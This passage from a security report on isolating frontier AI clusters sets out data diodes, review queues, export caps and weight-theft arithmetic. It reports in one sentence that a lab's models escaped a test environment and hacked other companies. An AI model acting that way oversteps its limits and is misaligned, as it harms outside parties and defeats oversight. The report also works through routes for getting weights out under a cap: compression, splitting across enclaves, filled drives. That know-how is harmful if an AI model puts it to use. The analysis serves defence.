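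A lab at the highest security level could not skip the checks in such an emergency. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the rules at this level allow no exceptions, even when systems are down. The lab would need reviewers on call and a rehearsed procedure for urgent patches. The SL5 draft also calls for two people, at least one with the highest clearance, to approve operations on protected weights, so both would have to be available at night.

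### What one-way links do to urgent work

On an ordinary network connection, the receiver confirms what has arrived and the sender resends anything missing. A data diode has no path for that confirmation. The receiver can detect a damaged file, but it can't request another copy over the same link.

The sender therefore has to include some redundancy in advance. If one file in 100 arrives damaged, and the errors are independent, sending every file twice cuts failures to one in 10,000 but doubles the traffic. Error-correcting codes can add less traffic. Two extra blocks for every ten increase it by only 20%, and the receiver can rebuild the data after losing any two of the twelve.

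Alarms need a different precaution, because when no alarm arrives, an outside operator can't tell whether the cluster is healthy or the link is broken. The cluster can send a short status message every minute, and the operator can treat a missing message as an alarm.

The diode itself adds little delay. Owl Cyber Defense, a diode manufacturer, claims in *How Data Diodes Secure Critical Government Networks* that its products add 2 milliseconds or less and that nothing needs to be resent within the rated speed. Even a delay many times longer would hardly matter to a person.

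Conversations are harder because a question and its answer need two separate paths. *Broadcast Zero-Trust Edge Computing* (Srinivasan and Vasu, 2026) proposes an AI terminal that can only receive data, and even its encryption keys must arrive through a separate optical channel. The terminal can run a model by itself, but it cannot request anything it lacks from the network.

In an isolated cluster with a diode in each direction, every exchange would pass through both outbound and inbound checks. An agent task with 134 turns makes 268 crossings. At 2 milliseconds each, the crossings add about half a second. With a one-minute check on each, they add almost four and a half hours. If an engineer needs ten exchanges to diagnose a fault, with a half-hour review in each direction, the reviews take ten hours. If the whole cluster is idle during that time, the delay costs $2 million.

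Sending complete jobs is therefore better than working interactively. An engineer can send in a script that runs twenty tests and returns one report, instead of choosing each test after seeing the last result. The script will sometimes test the wrong things, but each mistake adds only one exchange.

### Human review as a queue

Someone who reads 250 words a minute for six hours gets through 90,000 words, or about 0.5 megabytes. To read everything that the one-year limit allows out, a lab would need

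**5.5 gigabytes a day ÷ 0.495 megabytes per reader ≈ 11,100 readers**

This is eleven times the reference cluster's research staff. 100 readers would need about 110 days to review one day's exports.

Even with enough readers on average, messages can wait a long time. For a single reader, if requests arrive at random and review times vary widely, queueing theory gives

**average wait = average review time × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)**

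If a review takes ten minutes on average and the reviewer is busy half the time, a request waits ten minutes before its review starts. The wait rises to 90 minutes when the reviewer is busy 90% of the time, and to more than three hours at 95%. A lab that wants quick answers has to pay for reviewers who are often idle, or let urgent requests move ahead in the queue.

People can realistically read everything only in small flows. The agents' daily reports, at 80 megabytes, would need about 160 readers, and 1,000 stack traces of 10 kilobytes each would need 20. At the speeds assumed for grading transcripts, language models running on four accelerators could read the full 5.5 gigabytes a day, though an attacker might write text to mislead the models.

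Reading only a sample of the exports reduces the work and lets most messages leave immediately. Reading 1% would take about 110 people. If an insider sent 100 forbidden messages, these reviewers would have a 63% chance of reading at least one. But a training method that fits in a single message would get past them 99% of the time.

Messages in a fixed format skip the queue. An alarm might contain only a server number, one of 256 fault codes and the time of day, which fit in 5 bytes. A simple program can check every field in well under a second and reject any message that doesn't fit the format. The exfiltration control in the SL5 draft lists strict message formats as one of its techniques. These formats leave little room for smuggled text, but they can't describe a fault that nobody anticipated, and the lab has to review each new format before using it.

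Alarms and routine metrics suit fixed formats because they are urgent and predictable. Free text, such as an engineer's account of an unfamiliar fault, can usually wait a few hours for someone to read it.

### How much does isolation slow research?

Developers and security experts agree that strict security slows research, but nobody seems to have published measurements of how much. Government laboratories have long done classified computing on isolated networks, yet they don't appear to have published comparisons that would apply to AI research.

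The clearest statement from a frontier lab is OpenAI's, from August 2026. A month earlier, its models had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then moved research into more isolated environments, which it said brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It stopped research runs in which a model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each type of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

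This shows that a hurried move to isolation can be expensive, but it is weak evidence about the cost of working in isolation for years. OpenAI also used the pause to expand its monitoring, and it held back its largest planned run partly to gather more evidence about the model's behaviour. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that other research and product work continued. The only continuing overhead OpenAI quantified was monitoring, which takes roughly 20% of the computing used by the models it monitors, and a lab could run that monitoring without isolation.

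SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) gives an earlier, anecdotal account. It relays a Financial Times report, based on unnamed people close to the company, that tighter security had slowed development. OpenAI had taken some systems offline, but the complaints were about secrecy between teams. One person said "you either had everything or nothing", and added that access had since become more selective.

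Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted security specialists for their report on protecting algorithmic insights. The specialists generally did not dispute the need for strong protection or its high cost, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth that cost. Only one of the 20 workshop participants had expertise in AI research, so the group was better placed to judge the threats than the lost productivity.

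A member of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues in *Implications of the AI security gap* that approvals would "massively increase the research feedback cycle". The essay gives no data, only examples such as waiting for permission to run an experiment or for someone to unlock a workspace after a false alarm.

Better evidence may come. The page *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* from MATS, a research training programme, lists measuring researchers' productivity behind an air gap as a possible project. Anthropic could also publish the results of its own tests.

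A rough calculation shows how approval delays could add up. A researcher who makes 20 changes in an eight-hour day spends 24 minutes on each. If each change also had to wait 30 minutes for approval, the researcher could make about nine a day, or only one if approval took until the next morning. The real loss would be smaller because researchers can work on several things at once. Trying out code in the SL5 draft's outer network first would also avoid most of the waiting.

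## Can the outbound flows fit under a limit that protects the weights?

The reference cluster's outbound flows can fit under the limit only if the lab first cuts them to about 1/7,000 of their raw volume. The table combines the earlier estimates. The raw column shows what would cross the boundary if the lab sent everything unfiltered. In the reduced column, the lab exports metrics and draws the charts outside, exports only selected transcripts, and keeps the reinforcement learning sandboxes behind the limit. Each research agent sends out ten short plans a day for less capable models to carry out. The table leaves out the first loads of datasets and software, which total 12.7 petabytes.

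| Flow | Direction | Raw, per day | Reduced, per day | Rhythm | Longest useful delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset refreshes | inbound | 8.7 TB | 1.9 TB (no video) | monthly | days or weeks |
| Software and task environments | inbound | 10.6 TB | 0.6 TB | many times a day | hours to days |
| Tool results and history for agents | inbound | 51 TB | up to 2.2 TB | continuous | seconds |
| Monitoring data | outbound | 8.3 TB | 2.1 GB | every minute | minutes for alarms, hours for most of the rest |
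| Researchers' screens | outbound | 18 TB | none | working hours | seconds |
| Evaluation results, samples and interpretability findings | outbound | 2.9 TB | 1.5 GB | several times a day | hours |
| Research agents' text | outbound | 173 GB | 0.8 GB | continuous | seconds for commands, hours for plans |
| Commands from reinforcement learning | outbound | 91 GB | none | continuous | seconds |
| **Total outbound** | | **29 TB** | **4.4 GB** | | |

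Even after the reductions, about a thousand times more data enters than leaves. The inbound flows average about 440 megabits per second, which an ordinary data center link can easily carry.

### What fits

The reduced exports would total 4.4 gigabytes a day. That is 80% of the 5.5 gigabytes allowed by the one-year limit and 22% of the 20 gigabytes allowed by the looser limit, under which stealing the weights would take 100 days. Headline metrics and test scores together total 0.6 gigabytes a day, which fits easily under both limits. At that rate, stealing the weights would take nine years.

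The raw flows are far too large for either limit. Raw metrics are 1,500 times the one-year limit, and researchers' screens are 3,300 times that limit. The research agents' unfiltered text is much smaller, but still 31 times the one-year limit and almost nine times the looser limit.

Whether the total fits under the limit depends mostly on how the research agents work. The next table varies only what they send out and uses the reduced figures for monitoring and evaluation throughout.

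| What research agents send out | Total outbound, GB per day | Fits under 5.5 GB? | Fits under 20 GB? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports to people only | 3.7 | yes | yes |
| Ten plans per agent | 4.4 | yes | yes |
| Job requests with changed code | 7.0 | no | yes |
| All commands | 21 | no | no |
| All text | 177 | no | no |

All of these totals assume that the commands from reinforcement learning stay inside the cluster. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would presumably put the practice sandboxes outside the cluster. Sending commands to them would raise exports to about 95 gigabytes a day, and a limit that allowed this would let the weights leave in three weeks.

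The margin under the one-year limit is also smaller than the uncertainty in the estimates. If the lab sends its metrics in the bulkier 16-byte format and the selected transcripts are mostly long agent runs, the total rises from 4.4 to 10.2 gigabytes. The 100-day limit leaves much more room, since the exports could be four times the estimate and still fit.

### How small a copy would a thief accept?

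Both limits assume that the thief has to move 2 terabytes. Frontier labs do not publish exact file sizes for their best models, but the largest open-weight models give some idea. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Its files take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), or about 4.5 bits per parameter, because the company distributes the weights in a 4-bit format.

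Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also has 2.8 trillion parameters. In October it was still the largest open model in the world by parameter count (刘, 2026, *3万亿级参数规模，全球最大开源AI大模型上新*). It takes up about 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*).

If the weights take up 5.6 terabytes, a limit that makes them take a year to leave would allow 15 gigabytes of exports a day, more than three times what the reference cluster needs. But a thief could first round the weights to 4 bits, which would shrink them to 1.4 terabytes. To make that copy take a year to leave, the lab would have to limit exports to 3.8 gigabytes a day, which is less than the cluster needs. The lab therefore has to base the limit on the smallest copy a thief would find useful, even if it stores the weights at a higher precision. Halving the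 size of that copy halves the allowed rate.

How far a thief can compress a model depends on how much quality they will give up. Some developers train their models to work at 4 bits per weight, so a thief would lose little or nothing at that precision. Other models may lose some ability, but a state that wants a model for one purpose might accept that. A thief could also try leaving parts out. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page lists 896 "experts", sub-networks that specialise during training, of which the model uses only 16 for each token. A thief interested in a single subject might drop the experts that rarely contribute to it, though the damage is hard to predict.

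Under the SL5 draft, the weights are unencrypted only inside the accelerators. Encrypted files hardly compress, so a thief who could copy only the encrypted files would have to move them at nearly full size and then find the key. But a lab that sets its limit on the assumption that its other defences have failed can't count on encryption.

A thief who already has an earlier version of the model may need to take even less data. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, and frontier labs often improve models this way. For the reference cluster's model, the changes from one round of reinforcement learning might come to only 20 gigabytes. A full programme of further training would change many more weights, but the theft of an old version is still a reason for the lab to lower the limit for the new one.

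### More agents and more models

The next table varies one or two assumptions at a time. The last column shows how long a theft would take if the lab set its limit exactly at the volume it needs to export.

| Case | Smallest useful copy | Needed exports, GB per day | One-year limit, GB per day | 100-day limit, GB per day | Time for a theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference cluster | 2 TB | 4.4 | 5.5 | 20 | 455 days |
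| Model the size of Kimi K3's files | 1.56 TB | 4.4 | 4.3 | 15.6 | 355 days |
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 1 TB | 4.4 | 2.7 | 10 | 227 days |
| Weights rounded to 2 bits | 0.5 TB | 4.4 | 1.4 | 5 | 114 days |
| Ten times more agents | 2 TB | 11.6 | 5.5 | 20 | 172 days |
| Ten times more agents, 4-bit copy | 1 TB | 11.6 | 2.7 | 10 | 86 days |
| A smaller protected model in the same enclave | 0.2 TB | 4.4 | 0.55 | 2 | 45 days |

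The one-year limit works only in the first case, although it nearly works for a model with files as large as Kimi K3's. The 100-day limit still works with either heavy compression or ten times more agents. It fails if the lab has ten times more agents and the thief accepts a 4-bit copy.

Ten times more agents would not always export more data. If the agents send only job requests, the number of accelerators limits the traffic. If they send only reports, 100,000 agents would export as much as 10,000 agents that send plans.

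If several models share one limit, it must be low enough to protect the smallest model worth protecting. In the table's last case, an attacker could extract a 200-gigabyte model in 45 days at the rate the researchers need. The lab could put that model in its own enclave, with a lower limit and fewer users, or accept less protection for it.

The SL5 draft allows more than one Weight Enclave and caps the traffic leaving each, so storing the same weights in several enclaves can shorten the time needed to steal them. If four enclaves hold the same weights and each may export 5.5 gigabytes a day, a thief who has broken into all four can take a quarter of the file from each and finish in 91 days. To make the theft take a year, the four enclaves would have to share a single limit of 5.5 gigabytes a day, or about 1.4 gigabytes each.

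### Will the required exports stay small?

The SL5 draft relies on a hard cap only where the protected models are "substantially larger" than the required exports. The reference cluster's weights take up 2 terabytes. Its reduced exports add up to 0.44 terabytes over 100 days, which is less than a quarter of the weights. Over a year they reach 1.6 terabytes, and the weights are not "substantially larger" than that.

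Supporters of a hard cap can argue that a lab has a lot of control over what it needs to export. The whole research staff can read only about 0.7 gigabytes of text a day, however many agents produced it. The lab can move other flows, and the tools that use them, inside the enclave. Cankaya notes that traffic between a data center and the outside world is much smaller and less sensitive to delay than the traffic inside. This gives the argument only modest support, because it compares external traffic with internal traffic rather than with the size of the weights.

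One argument against relying on a cap comes from the draft's main use case, a lab close to fully automating its AI research. Such a lab would want as many agents as its computers can run, and their output could grow much faster than the size of its models. Moonshot AI's open-weight models show how this might happen. *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* (Willison, 2025) gives the size of Kimi K2, released in July 2025, as 959 gigabytes. A year later, Kimi K3 had 2.8 times as many parameters, but its files were only 1.6 times as large because the company had switched to a 4-bit format.

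Agent activity seems to have grown faster than the weights. *Kimi K2 Thinking* (Willison, 2025) describes a November 2025 version of Kimi K2 that could make 200 to 300 tool calls in a row. According to a summary on daily.dev, Kimi K2.6, a 2026 version, can coordinate 300 agents over 4,000 steps. Both versions have 1 trillion parameters, the same as the original K2. The two figures aren't quite comparable, since 4,000 steps shared among 300 agents average only about 13 each. Both are also maximums, and typical use may be far lower. Still, one task can now involve more than ten times as many steps with no increase in the size of the weights.

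The growth from Kimi K2 to K3 allows a rough projection, assuming weight files keep growing by a factor of 1.6 a year and the agents' plans are the only exports that grow. If the number of agents triples every year, the exports stay under the one-year limit for two years and exceed it in the third. If the number grows tenfold every year, they exceed it after one year. One company's models are a weak basis for a trend, and Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that file sizes could grow more slowly, because Moonshot AI improved that model with much more computing in the later stages of training and left the number of parameters unchanged.

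The two sides are partly discussing different flows. Exports for people have a natural ceiling, so a cap can work for them indefinitely, but commands for experiments have no such ceiling if the model and the experiments are on opposite sides of the boundary. The dispute is therefore mainly about where agent-written code may run. If it runs outside the enclave, as the SL5 draft intends, and the protected model directs every step, 10,000 agents already need more outbound traffic than the cap allows. Sending plans instead would keep traffic under the cap for longer, especially if the less capable models outside improved enough to work from shorter instructions. If a lab can safely run the experiments on the model's side of the limit, the number of agents matters much less.

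### Peaks and physical media

The reduced exports average 0.41 megabits per second, but the lab will not need them at an even rate. If researchers wanted all the data during an eight-hour working day, the link would have to carry 1.2 megabits per second. Much of the data also comes in batches. At a steady 0.5 megabits per second, sending the 160 megabytes of selected transcripts from one checkpoint would take 43 minutes, and sending the day's profiler traces would take more than two hours.

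A faster link with a counter would solve this. For example, the lab could use a 100-megabit-per-second link and a device that closes it once 5.5 gigabytes have left that day. The day's exports could leave in six minutes, but if an attacker disabled the counter, the weights could leave in 44 hours. A reasonable compromise is to keep the counter and use a link that physically cannot exceed 5 megabits per second. It would send the batch of transcripts in about four minutes, and if the counter failed, the weights would still take 37 days to leave.

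Encrypted physical media, which the SL5 draft requires for anything over the limit, suit large, infrequent transfers that nobody needs urgently:

- a week's complete evaluation transcripts, at about 160 gigabytes;
- a full set of diagnostic records for a chip supplier, at up to 100 gigabytes;
- a reduced set of activations for interpretability research, at about 310 gigabytes;
- an outside evaluator's monthly transcripts, at 2 gigabytes.

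Alarms, agent commands and screens are too urgent to travel this way.

Drives also add to what a thief can take. A thief who controlled what went onto the weekly transcript drive could get the weights out in about three months, however strict the network limit was. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the drive on the way, but not if the thief has already put the weights on it and an accomplice receives it. The lab therefore has to check the contents before a drive leaves or use media too small to carry the weights out quickly. A 25-gigabyte write-once disc easily holds the evaluator's monthly transcripts, and a thief who filled every disc with stolen data would still need more than six years to get the weights out.

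### Valuable methods can be very small

Permitted traffic could carry hidden weight data, for instance in the timing of messages or in fields that nobody can check, as Cankaya points out. An outbound limit protects a lab's methods even less. Some can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found in their July 2026 report for RAND.

The researchers saw no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. One of their examples is the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models. The idea is compact enough that someone could learn it by overhearing a phone call.

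Even methods too complicated to pass on in conversation could leave quickly under a data limit. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues mention training pipelines that take tens of thousands of lines of code. At 40 bytes per line, 50,000 lines come to 2 megabytes, which could leave in 32 seconds under the one-year limit of 0.5 megabits per second. The lab's entire codebase, assumed to be 80 gigabytes, could leave in 15 days.

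A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but a stolen training method can be worth more because the thief can apply it to every model they train afterwards, provided they have the accelerators, data and engineers. The report cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. For example, a rival that had learned early how to train models from human feedback could have made all its later models more useful. Other methods are worth less because they give an advantage for only a few weeks before others discover them.

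The volume of an export is therefore a poor guide to its sensitivity. In the reduced total, server readings for operators take up 0.72 gigabytes a day, but a rival would learn little from them about how the lab trains its models. A 1-kilobyte list of settings could contain the result of months of experiments. The agents' plans are a particular concern, because 10,000 agents each writing ten a day would send 100,000 short descriptions of unpublished research across the boundary daily. In the SL5 layout, these plans would stay within the air-gapped outer network. If a lab drew its only boundary around the weights and left its offices online, the plans would end up on ordinary office computers.

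Much of the risk does not involve the network. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted were most concerned about leaks through people, including employees who accidentally reveal something in a casual conversation or a conference talk.
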